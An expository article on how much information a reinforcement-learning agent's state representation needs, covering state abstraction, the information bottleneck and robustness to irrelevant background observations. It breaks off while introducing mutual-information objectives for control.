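# Sufficient and minimal state representations in reinforcement learning, and robustness to irrelevant observations

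## Relevant variables, irrelevant variables and what makes a representation sufficient

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a reward signal that scores the results. When the agent observes the world through a camera or another rich sensor, a learned function usually compresses the input into a smaller internal state, called a representation, and the agent chooses its actions from that. The representation must contain the information the agent needs to act well. It may also contain a lot of irrelevant information, and a policy trained on that information can fail when nothing else changes. Researchers study how little information is enough, and whether an agent is more reliable when its representation contains no more than that.

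Suppose a robot has to cross a room to a charging dock while a television plays on the far wall. The floor has 100 cells, and the television can show any of 1,000 frames. The camera captures both the robot's position and the frame, which makes 100,000 distinct situations, but only the 100 positions matter for reaching the dock.

The usual model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities p(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' next. Given the current state and action, earlier history does not change these probabilities. A policy assigns an action to each state. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives four steps later adds about 0.66 to the return. An observation is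 what the sensor delivers, here the camera image, and an encoder is the function that turns observations, or a history of them, into the representation.

Irrelevant variables can easily enter a state representation. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that the Markov property belongs to the model and not to the system it describes. If the last few states help to predict the next one, the modeller can restore the property by combining them all into a larger state. Designers who do not know which variables matter tend to do this.

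### The factored problem

The television example has a structure that a factored MDP makes explicit. In a factored MDP the state is a list of variables, each of which depends on only some of the others. Split the state into two parts, s = (x, e), where x is the robot's position and e is the frame on the screen. Then:

- the next state has probability p(x'|x,a) p(e'|e)
- the reward is r(x,a)
- the observation is o = g(x,e)

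A variable is relevant if it affects reward now or later, directly or through other variables. It is irrelevant, or a distractor, if it appears in the observation but affects neither the reward nor any relevant variable. The screen is a distractor because it affects only the image.

That an agent can ignore e follows from the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value of a state in terms of the states that may come after it:

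V*(x,e) = max over a of [ r(x,a) + γ Σ_x' Σ_e' p(x'|x,a) p(e'|e) V*(x',e') ]

Work backwards from the end. With one step left, the best value is the largest r(x,a), and e does not occur in it. Now suppose that with k steps left the value depends on x alone, and write it V_k(x). With k + 1 steps left, the inner sum over e' multiplies V_k(x') by probabilities that add up to one, so e drops out again:

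V_k+1(x) = max over a of [ r(x,a) + γ Σ_x' p(x'|x,a) V_k(x') ]

With a discount factor below one and bounded rewards, V_k approaches V* as k grows, so V* depends on x alone. The action that attains the maximum also depends only on x, so a robot that knows its position can act optimally without watching the television.

However, the robot receives the image o rather than x, so the argument helps only if an encoder can recover x from o. If the robot's position is hidden in some frames, the encoder also needs the history.

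### Influence and relevance

Whether an agent can influence a variable is easily confused with whether the variable matters for reward. A controllable variable responds to the agent's actions, directly or indirectly, and an exogenous variable does not. All four combinations of controllability and relevance to reward occur on an ordinary drive to work, if the reward is for arriving safely and on time.

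| | Matters for reward | Does not matter for reward |
|---|---|---|
| **The driver can influence it** | the car's speed | the radio station |
| **The driver cannot influence it** | the traffic light ahead | a billboard beside the road |

Variables like the traffic light, which the agent can't control but needs to observe, cause trouble most often. An agent that discards everything outside its control will drive through a red light. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez (2019), in *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes*, give the example of a household robot that can ignore the weather when doing the laundry but must account for it when mowing the lawn. The robot doesn't control the weather in either case, but the same variable can be relevant to one task and irrelevant to another.

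In the factored MDP, x contains every variable in the left-hand column, including the traffic light, whose transitions don't depend on the action. The form p(e'|e) describes the billboard but not the radio, which would need p(e'|e,a). The derivation still holds with this change because it only requires that the probabilities of e' sum to one. Whether the agent can ignore a variable depends on its relevance, not on whether the agent can control it.

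There is an awkward case in between. A variable can affect the reward and still give the agent no reason to attend to it. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, study problems where the reward is a sum of two terms, one that depends only on exogenous variables and one that the agent can affect. The value function then splits into two sums as well, and the choice of action enters only the second. Any policy that is optimal for the second part is optimal for the whole problem. If the charging robot also earned a bonus on sunny days, whatever it did, the sun would change its return and never its route. (An exogenous variable that also enters the second term, as the traffic light would, has to stay.)

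Such a bonus still adds noise to the signal from which the agent learns. Dietterich and colleagues give a bound on the number of trial runs needed to estimate a policy's value, and this bound is proportional to the variance of the return. If the exogenous part of the return has variance 9 and the rest has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the bound is ten times what it would be without the exogenous part. When the two parts are negatively correlated, they partly cancel, so removing the exogenous part can increase the variance.

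### Three grades of sufficiency

The sunshine bonus shows that "everything needed to act well" is ambiguous. The agent can ignore the sun if it only needs to choose the right action, but not if it needs to predict its return. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the competing standards into one scheme. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a shorter paper on transfer by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the scheme with five types of abstraction, three of which matter most here.

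An encoder merges two states if it gives both the same output. We write Q*(s,a) for the best expected return after taking action a in state s. The grades of sufficiency differ in what two states must share before the encoder may merge them.

| Grade | What merged states must share | Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Control-sufficient | an action that is optimal in all of them | can settle on a suboptimal policy |
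| Value-sufficient | the value Q*(s,a) of every action | converges to an optimal policy |
| Model-sufficient | for every action, the expected reward and the odds of moving to each merged group | converges to an optimal policy |

Model-sufficiency is the condition known as bisimulation. It implies value-sufficiency, by the same backward argument as before, and value-sufficiency implies control-sufficiency. Neither converse holds. The sunshine bonus raises the value of every action by the same amount, so an encoder that drops the sun can be control-sufficient without being value-sufficient. An encoder can also be value-sufficient without being model-sufficient. If one state gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives nothing now and 1 on the next step, the two have equal values without discounting. A value-sufficient encoder may therefore merge them, but a model-sufficient encoder may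 not, because their immediate rewards differ. An encoder that drops the television can meet all three conditions.

Q-learning, in the last column, is a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It needs no model of the environment. When it runs on a representation, it treats states that the representation merges together as a single state.

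### Why the weakest grade can defeat learning

A representation can support the optimal policy and still prevent an agent from finding it. In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone (2005) use a four-state example to show how this happens.

The states have two variables, X and Y, each 0 or 1, and there are two actions, solid and dashed. An episode starts at X = 0 and moves to X = 1, where either action ends it. From X = 0, solid gives a reward of 0 and leads to a good state in which both actions give 3. Dashed gives 1 and leads to a poor state in which solid gives 0 and dashed gives 1. The good and poor states differ only in Y. Taking solid when X = 0 and dashed when X = 1 is therefore optimal, with a total reward of 3. This policy doesn't depend on Y, so an encoder that keeps only X is control-sufficient.

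Q-learning run on X alone treats the good and poor states as a single state, whose estimated value v is some blend of what the agent has collected in each. At X = 0, solid is worth 0 + v and dashed is worth 1 + v, so dashed looks better by one point whatever v is. The agent therefore learns to take dashed, reaches the poor state and collects at most 2.

Merging the states has removed the evidence that the solid action was worth taking. Methods that learn value estimates work backwards from later states, so the representation must separate later states with different values even when the same action is best in both, as value-sufficiency requires. Walsh and colleagues report that planning by dynamic programming on a control-sufficient abstraction can also return a suboptimal policy, even when the true model is known. They add that methods that search over policies directly, without value estimates,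 may still succeed. Their scheme also includes an intermediate type of abstraction, in which merged states share the best action and its value but can differ on the other actions. With this type, Q-learning's estimates may never converge, but the policy derived from them is optimal.

### Minimal sufficient representations

A sufficient representation is minimal if removing anything more would make it insufficient. This definition is incomplete until the grade of sufficiency is specified, as a grid world from Walsh and colleagues shows. Its state consists of two coordinates, X and Y, a Color and a Counter. One action advances the Color, at a cost that depends on the current Color. Another advances the Counter at a flat cost of 1. The Counter, like the radio station in the earlier table, affects nothing.

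Walsh and colleagues computed which variables each grade retains. Preserving all optimal action values requires Color, X and Y, because Color determines how bad the colour-changing action is. Preserving only the best action and its value requires just X and Y, because the colour-changing action is never worth taking. Preserving the best action alone requires only X, but an agent that plans using only X ends up with a suboptimal policy, for the reason already given.

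Whether a minimal representation is unique also depends on the grade of sufficiency. Value-sufficiency always has a single coarsest grouping, which puts together exactly the states with identical action values. Control-sufficiency may have several minimal groupings, because actions can tie for optimal. For example, if only "left" is optimal in one state, only "right" in a second, and both in a third, the third state can join either of the others, and each choice gives two groups.

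A stricter version of the problem allows the encoder only to select from the original variables, not to mix them. In *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call a set G of variables sufficient if it meets two conditions. First, given the action, G determines the expected reward as well as the full state does. Second, given the action and the current values of G, the variables outside G add no information about the next values of G. This is model-sufficiency for subsets of variables. The minimal sufficient state is the smallest sufficient set.

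A smallest sufficient subset of the variables always exists, because the full set is sufficient and has finitely many subsets. Ma and colleagues also state that this subset is unique if the transition probabilities are strictly positive, meaning that every state can follow every other under every action.

The smallest sufficient set of variables may not be unique when variables are duplicated. If the state lists the robot's position in metres and again in centimetres, either copy will do. Jong and Stone also noticed that each copy is irrelevant given the other, but the two together are not irrelevant. Positivity rules out such duplicates because it requires every combination of values to have positive probability, and two copies can never disagree. Suppose positivity holds and two different sets are both sufficient. The expected reward depends only on the first set, and also only on the second,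 so it can depend only on the variables they share. The same holds for the next values of the shared variables. The overlap is therefore sufficient and smaller than at least one of the sets, so there cannot be two different smallest sets. This argument requires only that all combinations of values occur, so it applies to the charging robot even though the robot cannot jump across the room in one step.

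The set is harder to find than to define, because the obvious methods can miss relevant variables or keep irrelevant ones. Ma and colleagues simulated a process with 20 variables. The first affects the reward directly, and the second affects it only through the first. The next nine evolve predictably over time but don't affect the reward, and the last nine are pure noise. Selecting the variables that predict the immediate reward found the first but missed the second. Selecting those that predict the reward together with the whole next state found both and discarded the noise, but kept all nine predictable variables that don't affect the reward. Their own procedure starts with the variables that predict the reward, adds those that predict the next values of the variables already chosen, and repeats until there are no more to add. It most often returned exactly the first two.

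They also applied it to hospital records of sepsis patients with 47 variables. A policy learned from the three variables it selected had an estimated return of 0.31, against −2.34 for a policy that used all 47. A competing method also selected three variables but scored −1.26, so selecting few variables is not enough to get a high return. These returns are estimated from logged treatment data because nobody ran the policies on patients. They are evidence about how well an agent learns from limited data, not about how well it performs when the irrelevant variables change.

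### Earlier work on removing irrelevant variables

The idea of tracing relevance back from the reward comes from planning research, where the model is known but large. In the 1990s, Richard Dearden and Boutilier developed a method that ranks variables by their influence on the reward and keeps the most important ones. It then adds the variables that influence those through the effects of actions, and repeats this step until the list stops growing. In a survey, Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the method with an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. If coffee requests carry by far the largest reward, then the robot's location and whether it is holding coffee matter too, and the planner can delete mail and tidiness. The result is approximate because mail and tidiness also earn some reward. In *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, Dearden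 and Boutilier present such abstractions as a way to reach approximately optimal solutions quickly. Boutilier and colleagues note that a weakness of the method is that it ignores what the agent can control, so it may keep an important variable that the agent can't affect and drop a less important one that the agent could have improved.

Reinforcement learning researchers also studied this question, without assuming a known model. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* opens with the example of a person walking from the bedroom to the kitchen, who doesn't need to think about where the car is. The paper investigates when an agent that breaks its task into subtasks can safely ignore such details.

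Jong and Stone wanted the agent to discover the irrelevant variables itself. They call a set of variables policy irrelevant at a state if some action stays optimal there whatever values those variables take. Their test domain was a simulated taxi with 500 states, in which the passenger's destination matters only once the passenger is aboard. They trained 25 separate Q-learning agents and applied a statistical test to the resulting value estimates. The test picked out the destination correctly. However, in slides for the same work, they marked only one of four learned rules as good. They marked the other three as bad, two because of testing or classification errors and one because it held only for that task.

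They knew from the four-state example that merging states outright was risky, so they made each abstraction optional. The agent could choose to ignore certain variables for a while, just as it chose any other action, and it learned not to where this reduced its reward. On larger taxi maps with random obstacles, agents with these options reached an optimal policy much faster than agents without them.

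All of these exact notions allow an encoder to merge two states only if they agree completely on the chosen standard. This limits their practical use because, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) observe in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, no two situations are exactly alike in many environments. They therefore study approximate abstractions, which merge states that are nearly equivalent.

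### Measuring information in bits

A learned encoder does not usually delete whole variables. It mixes them, and a representation may carry some faint trace of the television. Mutual information measures how much. Written I(X;Y), it is the number of bits that knowing one random variable gives about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Suppose the charging dock is equally likely to be on the left or the right of the room, and a lamp signals one side. Before looking at the lamp, the robot has one bit of uncertainty about the dock's location. If the lamp is always correct, looking removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between lamp and dock is 1 bit. If the lamp signals a side at random, the mutual information is 0. If the lamp is correct nine times out of ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after looking, so the mutual information is about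 0.53 bits.

Conditional mutual information measures how much information one variable adds about another once a third is known. Dietterich and colleagues use it to search for exogenous variables. The action and the rest of the state should add almost no information about such a variable's next value once its current value is known.

The measure doesn't distinguish useful information from useless information. If the television is showing one of two equally likely channels, a representation that records the channel holds one bit about the screen, and one that records which side the dock is on holds one bit about the goal. The robot needs to know the dock's side to choose which way to turn, but the channel is useless to it.

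## Why a sufficient representation can fail when only the background changes

A robot whose representation records which side the dock is on and which channel the television is showing has all the information it needs to reach the dock. It may still fail when someone changes the channel. The usual explanation for this failure starts from the camera image, and is also used to argue for smaller representations as the fix.

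The raw image is control-sufficient if it shows the robot's position x. Any representation that keeps x is also control-sufficient, no matter how much of the screen e it keeps.

Training, however, constrains the policy only on the images the robot sees. Suppose the television shows 100 of its 1,000 frames during training. With 100 positions, the robot can see 10,000 images, and its actions on the other 90,000 don't affect its training return. If the robot has four possible moves, then 4^90,000 different policies agree on every training image and earn the same training return, but only a tiny fraction of them still reach the dock when a new frame appears. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point more generally, stating that many policies may fit the observed data but few capture the mechanisms that produced it.

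A policy that depends on x alone doesn't have this problem. Write its action as f(x). Its expected return is

E[ Σ_t γ^t r(x_t, f(x_t)) ]

and the positions follow p(x'|x, f(x)). The screen occurs in neither expression, so any other process can replace p(e'|e) and the expected return stays exactly the same. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, study families of environments that share their states, dynamics and rewards and differ only in what the agent observes. They note that a policy unaffected by the varying part of the observation earns a constant return across the whole family. The condition has to hold for new images as well as old ones. If an unfamiliar frame makes the encoder report the wrong position, the policy no longer depends on x alone.

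A policy can depend on the screen only through what its representation records about the screen. Compression can reduce what is recorded, which leaves the policy less to depend on. The smallest sufficient representation should record nothing about the screen.

### A bound on irrelevant information

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, turn this intuition into an inequality. They work with an observation O, a target Y that the learner wants to infer from it, and a representation Z computed from O, possibly with some added randomness. They define the key terms as follows:

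- Z is sufficient for Y if I(Z;Y) = I(O;Y), so the encoder has lost no information about the target.
- Z is minimal if I(Z;O) is the smallest among all sufficient representations.
- N is a nuisance if it affects O but is independent of Y, so that I(N;Y) = 0.
- Z is invariant to N if I(Z;N) = 0.

Here, the size of a representation means how much information it contains, so a vector of a thousand numbers can be smaller than a vector of ten.

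The derivation needs Z to depend on Y and N only through O. In that case Z can't hold more information about the pair (Y,N) than it holds about O, a fact known as the data processing inequality:

I(Z; Y,N) ≤ I(Z;O)

The chain rule for mutual information splits the left-hand side into the information about N and the information about Y once N is known:

I(Z; Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N)

Because Y and N are independent, learning N first leaves the uncertainty about Y as it was. Having N in hand while reading Z can only reduce what uncertainty remains. So I(Z;Y|N) is at least I(Z;Y), and sufficiency makes I(Z;Y) equal to I(O;Y). Putting these together gives

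I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;O) − I(O;Y)

The right-hand side is the total information in the representation minus the part about the target. This difference is the most information Z can hold about any nuisance.

Achille and Soatto also prove a partial converse. When Y is discrete, there is a nuisance N such that Y and N together determine O. For this nuisance, the inequality becomes an equality, up to a correction no larger than H(Y|O), the uncertainty about the target that remains after seeing the observation. If the observation determines the target, the correction is zero. A sufficient representation that isn't minimal must then carry information about at least one nuisance. They conclude that a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as possible if and only if it is minimal. However, the nuisance in this converse is a mathematical construction and need not be anything that will change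 in the robot's room.

The bound assumes that N and Y are independent. Suppose the television always shows an arrow towards the dock, and the representation keeps only the arrow. Then I(Z;N) is 1 bit, while the right-hand side is 1 − 1 = 0. The bound fails because the arrow is informative about the target and so isn't a nuisance. The bound also assumes that Z depends on N only through O, so when the encoder has a memory, O must stand for the whole history and not just the latest image. If Z has lost some information about Y, the same derivation gives a weaker bound, with I(Z;Y) subtracted instead of I(O;Y).

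### What the target stands for in control

Achille and Soatto's main setting is classification, where Y is a label. An agent has no labels, so someone must choose what Y is. In their paper on control, *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017), they let Y be any task variable, such as the control input. They argue that this variable usually has far fewer dimensions than the data, and that control does not require predicting the data. A driver can decide to steer right without modeling how every surface reflects light.

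The grade of sufficiency the bound refers to depends on the choice of Y. If Y is the optimal action, a sufficient Z is control-sufficient, and Jong and Stone's four-state example showed that Q-learning can still fail with such a representation. If Y is the list of optimal action values, Z is value-sufficient. If Y is the next camera image, the current television frame usually helps predict it, so the frame is no longer a nuisance and a sufficient representation has to keep it.

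Because control also happens over time, Achille and Soatto require two things of a representation. It must be enough to predict the task variable at later steps, given the actions taken in between, and to compute its own next value when a new observation arrives. A representation that gives the right action now but has lost a signal needed in ten steps fails the first requirement.

Reinforcement learning also differs from classification in that the agent's policy determines which observations it sees. All the quantities in the bound refer to a single probability distribution over observations, but that distribution can change as the policy improves during training. The same encoder can therefore hold more or less information about the same nuisance.

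### An example with eight backgrounds

Let x be one bit that indicates whether the dock is on the robot's left or right, and let the television show one of eight frames, encoded by three independent, uniformly random bits. The observation O then contains 4 bits. The correct action Y is to turn towards the dock, so Y = x and I(O;Y) = 1 bit.

A representation that keeps everything has I(Z;O) = 4 bits, so by the bound it can hold at most 4 − 1 = 3 bits about the background, and it holds all three. The minimal code keeps only x, so I(Z;O) = 1 bit, the bound is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the code holds nothing about the background.

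The simplest policy for the robot is a lookup table with one entry for each value of the code. During training, the robot sees four of the eight backgrounds, each with the dock on both sides, and learns the right action for every code it sees. For a code it has never seen, it guesses between the two actions. If the code keeps everything, the robot is right every time on the four training backgrounds and half the time on the other four, so its accuracy over all eight is (4 × 1 + 4 × ½) / 8 = 75%. If the code is x alone, the table has only two entries, training fills both, and the robot is right every time.

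Codes in between can be worked out as well, by averaging over the 70 possible choices of four training backgrounds.

| The code keeps | I(Z;O) | Information about the background | Average accuracy over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |
| x and one background bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 99.3% |
| x and two background bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 89.3% |
| x and all three background bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 75% |

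Each extra bit in the representation doubles the number of entries in the table, and the same amount of training has to fill them all. One extra bit does almost no harm, because four random backgrounds nearly always include both of its values. The harm depends on how much irrelevant information the representation keeps relative to the variety of the training data.

The example can also show how an agent might find the minimal code. The information bottleneck is an objective that rewards information about a target and penalises information about the input. In the form that Achille and Soatto use, the encoder minimises

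H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;O)

where H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about the target that remains given the code, and β sets the price of a bit. A code that keeps nothing scores 1, because the dock's side remains unknown. A code that keeps only x scores β, and a code that keeps everything scores 4β. For any price between 0 and 1 the code that keeps only x wins. At a price of 0 it ties with the code that keeps everything, and above 1 the objective prefers to know nothing at all.

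Achille and Soatto tried a related penalty on photographs. They trained a network to recognise 40 attributes of celebrity faces while limiting the information in its weights, which their theory connects to the information in its representations. A second network then tried to reconstruct each face from the representation. As the limit tightened, the reconstructed faces kept their features, but the backgrounds and hairstyles became more random. The theory predicts this for a classifier on images like those in its training set.

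### Whether robustness requires the smallest representation

Robustness to background changes does not strictly require a minimal representation. Suppose the code keeps all four bits, but a policy that uses only the first bit replaces the lookup table. The representation is as far from minimal as it can be, yet the robot turns towards the dock against every background. A policy that ignores e guarantees an unchanged return, and such a policy can use any representation that contains x. Robustness does not even require the policy to ignore e, because the policy could choose different but equally good actions against different backgrounds without lowering the return.

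A minimal representation makes such a policy unavoidable, as long as the representation stays minimal on the new inputs. Whether it does is a separate question. Mutual information between the code and the background is an average over backgrounds:

I(Z;E) = Σ_e p(e) D(e)

Here D(e) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of codes on background e differs from the overall distribution. A background that never occurs in training has p(e) = 0, so it contributes nothing to the sum, however the encoder represents it.

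A simple encoder can exploit this gap by outputting x on the four training backgrounds and 0 on all the others. Over the training data, this code is sufficient and minimal and contains no information about the background, so it passes every test that the bound provides. But a robot that relies on it always turns the same way on unfamiliar backgrounds and is right half the time there. Over all eight backgrounds it scores 75%, the same as the lookup table on the full observation. The fault is detectable only when the measurements include the new backgrounds. Over all eight, the code contains about 0.31 bits of information about the background and no longer determines x.

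Real encoders are smoother than this one, and there is no evidence that training favours such a code. But the bit count can't provide the guarantee, which has to come from something else, such as the network's architecture, its optimisation, or the variety of the data.

Rare events also contribute little to this average. Suppose one particular frame appears once in every 1,000 steps during training, and the code contains x plus a flag that marks this frame. The flag adds only about 0.011 bits. If the policy has learned to turn the wrong way whenever the flag is up, it makes one mistake in 1,000 steps, so training provides only a weak signal to correct it. If the television later sticks on that frame, the robot turns the wrong way every time. Keeping the amount of irrelevant information in the code small therefore doesn't limit how much the return can fall after a distractor shift. Limiting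 the fall would require constraining the policy's behaviour for each background separately.

To the objection that a minimal representation is invariant by definition, Achille and Soatto reply that compression and invariance "are not the same thing", which is why the connection needs a proof. The proof holds for a fixed distribution, but the distribution changes when a robot moves to a new room.

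A weaker claim still holds and is useful. When an agent has limited data and no other reason to prefer a policy that ignores the background, having fewer irrelevant bits in its representation gives it fewer ways to fail, as the table of codes shows. Compression is therefore one possible way to achieve robustness.

### Varying the background during training

A more direct method is to show the agent the changes it will have to ignore. Data augmentation randomly alters the training images, for example by shifting, recolouring or covering parts of them, while keeping the actions and rewards the same. In domain randomisation, the designer varies the simulator itself, changing textures, lighting or other properties from one episode to the next, hoping that the real world will look like one more variation.

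In the example with eight backgrounds, either method amounts to training on all eight. The lookup table then has all 16 entries filled and is always right. The agent's behaviour becomes invariant to the background without any compression of the code, which still contains all the background information.

*DeGuV* (2025), a method for robot manipulation, combines augmentation with a form of deletion, in which the agent learns to mask distracting pixels before encoding the rest. *DeGuV* argues that minimising the agent's Bellman error should teach it a good policy and a good mask together, because distractions don't change the optimal action values Q*. But the agent can also get the correct values from an unmasked image, so minimising this error on a fixed set of backgrounds doesn't favour masking. Augmentation makes masking useful because it keeps changing the pixels that the mask should cover.

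Supporters of compression reply that these methods require prior knowledge of what can vary without affecting the task. If a designer randomises what is on the television but not whether the curtains are open, the robot will cope with new programmes but perhaps not with sunlight. Varying too much can also remove information the task needs. Recolouring images at random is harmless for a robot that finds its dock by shape, but it would destroy the signal for a car that has to stop at a red light. Song and colleagues describe synthetic tasks where prior knowledge makes the problem trivial, because the irrelevant numbers always occupy the same places in the observation and it is enough to penalise the policy's connections to those places.

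The main advantage of a bottleneck is that it needs no such list. Less obviously, it can remove only variation that the training data contain. If the television shows the same frame throughout training, the screen has no entropy and every encoder holds zero bits about it, so the penalty can't favor encoders that ignore the screen. Augmentation adds that variation by hand, so an agent may well benefit from both.

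### Many policies that fit, and which one training finds

Perhaps agents learn to ignore distractors through ordinary training, without a bottleneck or augmentation.

Song and colleagues first found evidence to the contrary in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Their agents trained on 47 levels, with a reward for moving to the right. Maps of which pixels influenced the policy highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures, all of which change as the character advances. The scoreboard was enough by itself: an agent that saw nothing else still reached the same training reward of 5,000. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. (A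 timer that tracks progress is correlated with relevant variables, so Achille and Soatto's bound doesn't treat it as a nuisance.)

To isolate the effect, Song and colleagues built tasks where the cause is known. The simplest is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is linear in the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. The agent observes 100 numbers that encode the state the same way on every level, and 1,000 more that encode it differently on each level. The policy multiplies the observation by a matrix to give the action.

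On a single training level, this problem has infinitely many best policies. In a one-dimensional version, let the best action be −s, where s is the state, and let the observation contain s and a second number that equals s on the training level. A policy can output the negative of a weighted average of the two numbers, with weight α on the first and 1 − α on the second. Its action on the training level is −s for every α, so all these policies perform equally well in training. On a new level where the second number equals −s, the policy with α = 1 still acts correctly, but the policy with α = ½ averages s and −s and outputs zero.

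Which of them the agent learns depends on how it learns. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random starting point can't remove the weight on the misleading numbers, so some loss on new levels is unavoidable. In experiments on the full problem, the loss grew roughly with the square root of how many misleading numbers there were.

They also found that larger networks often did better. Adding linear layers to the policy network doesn't change which policies it can express, but it reduced the loss on new levels. In another test, the policy saw only the misleading part of the observation, so it could score well only by memorising each level. A network with about 600,000 parameters could memorise 30 levels but not 50. One with 622,000 could memorise 2 but not 5, and one with 823,000 couldn't memorise even 2. The last two networks have a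 different design, with connections that skip layers, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Still, it shows that a network with more parameters may depend less on the background, which fits Achille and Soatto's advice to measure information instead of counting parameters or dimensions.

Song and colleagues trained a range of image-recognition networks on 100 levels of *CoinRun*, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The networks scored 9 or 10 on the training levels and between 2.5 and 6.5 on new ones. CoinRun levels also differ in their layout, so the background can't account for all of the difference in scores.

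### Does training discard distractors by itself?

Those experiments measured returns, whereas *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) measured the information in the representation directly. Its agents used recurrent neural networks, which summarize the history in a hidden state that they update after every observation.

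One of their tasks is a T-shaped maze. The first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember which way to turn while it walks along a corridor of length 50. The researchers added either one or four irrelevant variables to this task. Each variable follows a random walk, moving by a random amount at every step, and the agent receives a noisy reading of it. The agents learned action values with a recurrent form of Q-learning whose objective had no term for compression.

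At intervals during training, Lambrechts and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief about each group of variables, which is the probability distribution over their true values given everything observed so far. As the agent improved, information about the relevant variables rose and information about the irrelevant ones fell. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached an optimal policy. The pattern was the same in a second task, where agents walked up a mountain with only noisy altitude readings. In that task, agents took longer to reach their best policy when there were more irrelevant variables.

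Ordinary reward training therefore removed some, but not all, of the information about distractors. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the hidden state of the gated recurrent unit, the main network type Lambrechts and colleagues report, still held more information about the irrelevant variables than about the relevant ones. They attribute this to the high entropy of the random walks. The maze itself has 102 non-terminal combinations of position and layout, which an optimal agent visits equally often, so it can supply at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.7 bits of information. Four random walks can supply much more. An agent can therefore act optimally with a representation that mostly encodes irrelevant variables.

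Results also varied with the type of network. Two of the five types did not come close to the best return once there were four irrelevant variables. In one of these, the bistable recurrent cell, the information about irrelevant variables did not fall even when there was only one. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) offers a general explanation for such failures. A large enough policy could learn to ignore irrelevant inputs, but training on a finite budget can give too much weight to those that happen to correlate with the state or with progress through an episode. The paper proposes masking those inputs before the agent starts to learn a policy.

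These measurements are limited as evidence about robustness. The estimator gives a lower bound on mutual information, so a falling estimate suggests but doesn't prove that information is disappearing. In the plain maze, the estimate reached about 6.5 bits out of a theoretical maximum of 6.7, which is reassuring for the relevant variables, but there is no comparable check for the random walks. More importantly, Lambrechts and colleagues did not change how the random walks behaved after training, so their study gives no returns under a distractor shift. They did vary the agent's behaviour, rather than the background, by testing the original tasks with histories from noisier policies, up to fully random ones, and found that information about the state still rose during training.

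Reward also provides little information for learning a representation. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) describes learning from reward alone as challenging in complex tasks. Many methods therefore add a second objective, such as predicting what comes next. The choice of this objective affects which variables the representation keeps.

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) compares the two signals on a simulated aircraft engine whose true state can be checked. The state consists of wear, which builds up slowly, and fouling, a layer of dust and deposits that hides the wear until the agent's maintenance removes the deposits. One encoder learned from reward through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The other learned from the sensor data through a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a self-supervised method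 that predicts representations of the data instead of the raw readings.

The encoder trained on reward tracked the fouling, which the policy has to react to, and discarded the wear, which the policy could do without. It thus behaved much as a minimal representation should. The predictive encoder recovered the wear better but was invariant to the fouling. Invariance is useful only when the policy does not need the discarded variable, and a prediction objective has no access to the reward that would identify such variables.

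The study then trained PPO on top of the frozen predictive encoder. This combination matched ordinary PPO on the default reward while retaining better information about wear. That result is hard to reconcile with an encoder that is invariant to fouling. Either the encoder kept enough information about fouling for the policy, or lacking that information lowers the default reward only slightly. The frozen encoder can also be reused for other tasks. An operator could later use it to predict when the engine will wear out, whereas the encoder trained on reward alone has discarded the information needed for that.

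## The catcher game: which information objectives keep enough to act

In the video game *catcher*, a piece of fruit falls and the player slides a paddle left or right to catch it. The player can't influence the fruit but must watch it to score. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues used this game in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) to test whether common objectives for training an encoder preserve what a policy needs. They show that two of the three objectives they studied can discard a relevant variable, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

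Their standard is value-sufficiency, which means that any states the encoder merges have the same optimal action values. Because the encoder learns before the task is known, they require this for every reward function that depends on the state. They call an objective sufficient only if every representation that maximises it meets this standard.

### Three objectives

Z is the code of the current state, Z_next is the code of the next state, Z_later is the code of some later state, and A is the action.

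- Forward information, I(Z_next; Z, A), is high when the current code and the action together predict the next code.
- State-only information, I(Z_later; Z), is high when the current code predicts a later code without any knowledge of the action.
- Inverse information, I(A; Z_later | Z), is high when the codes before and after an action reveal which action the agent took.

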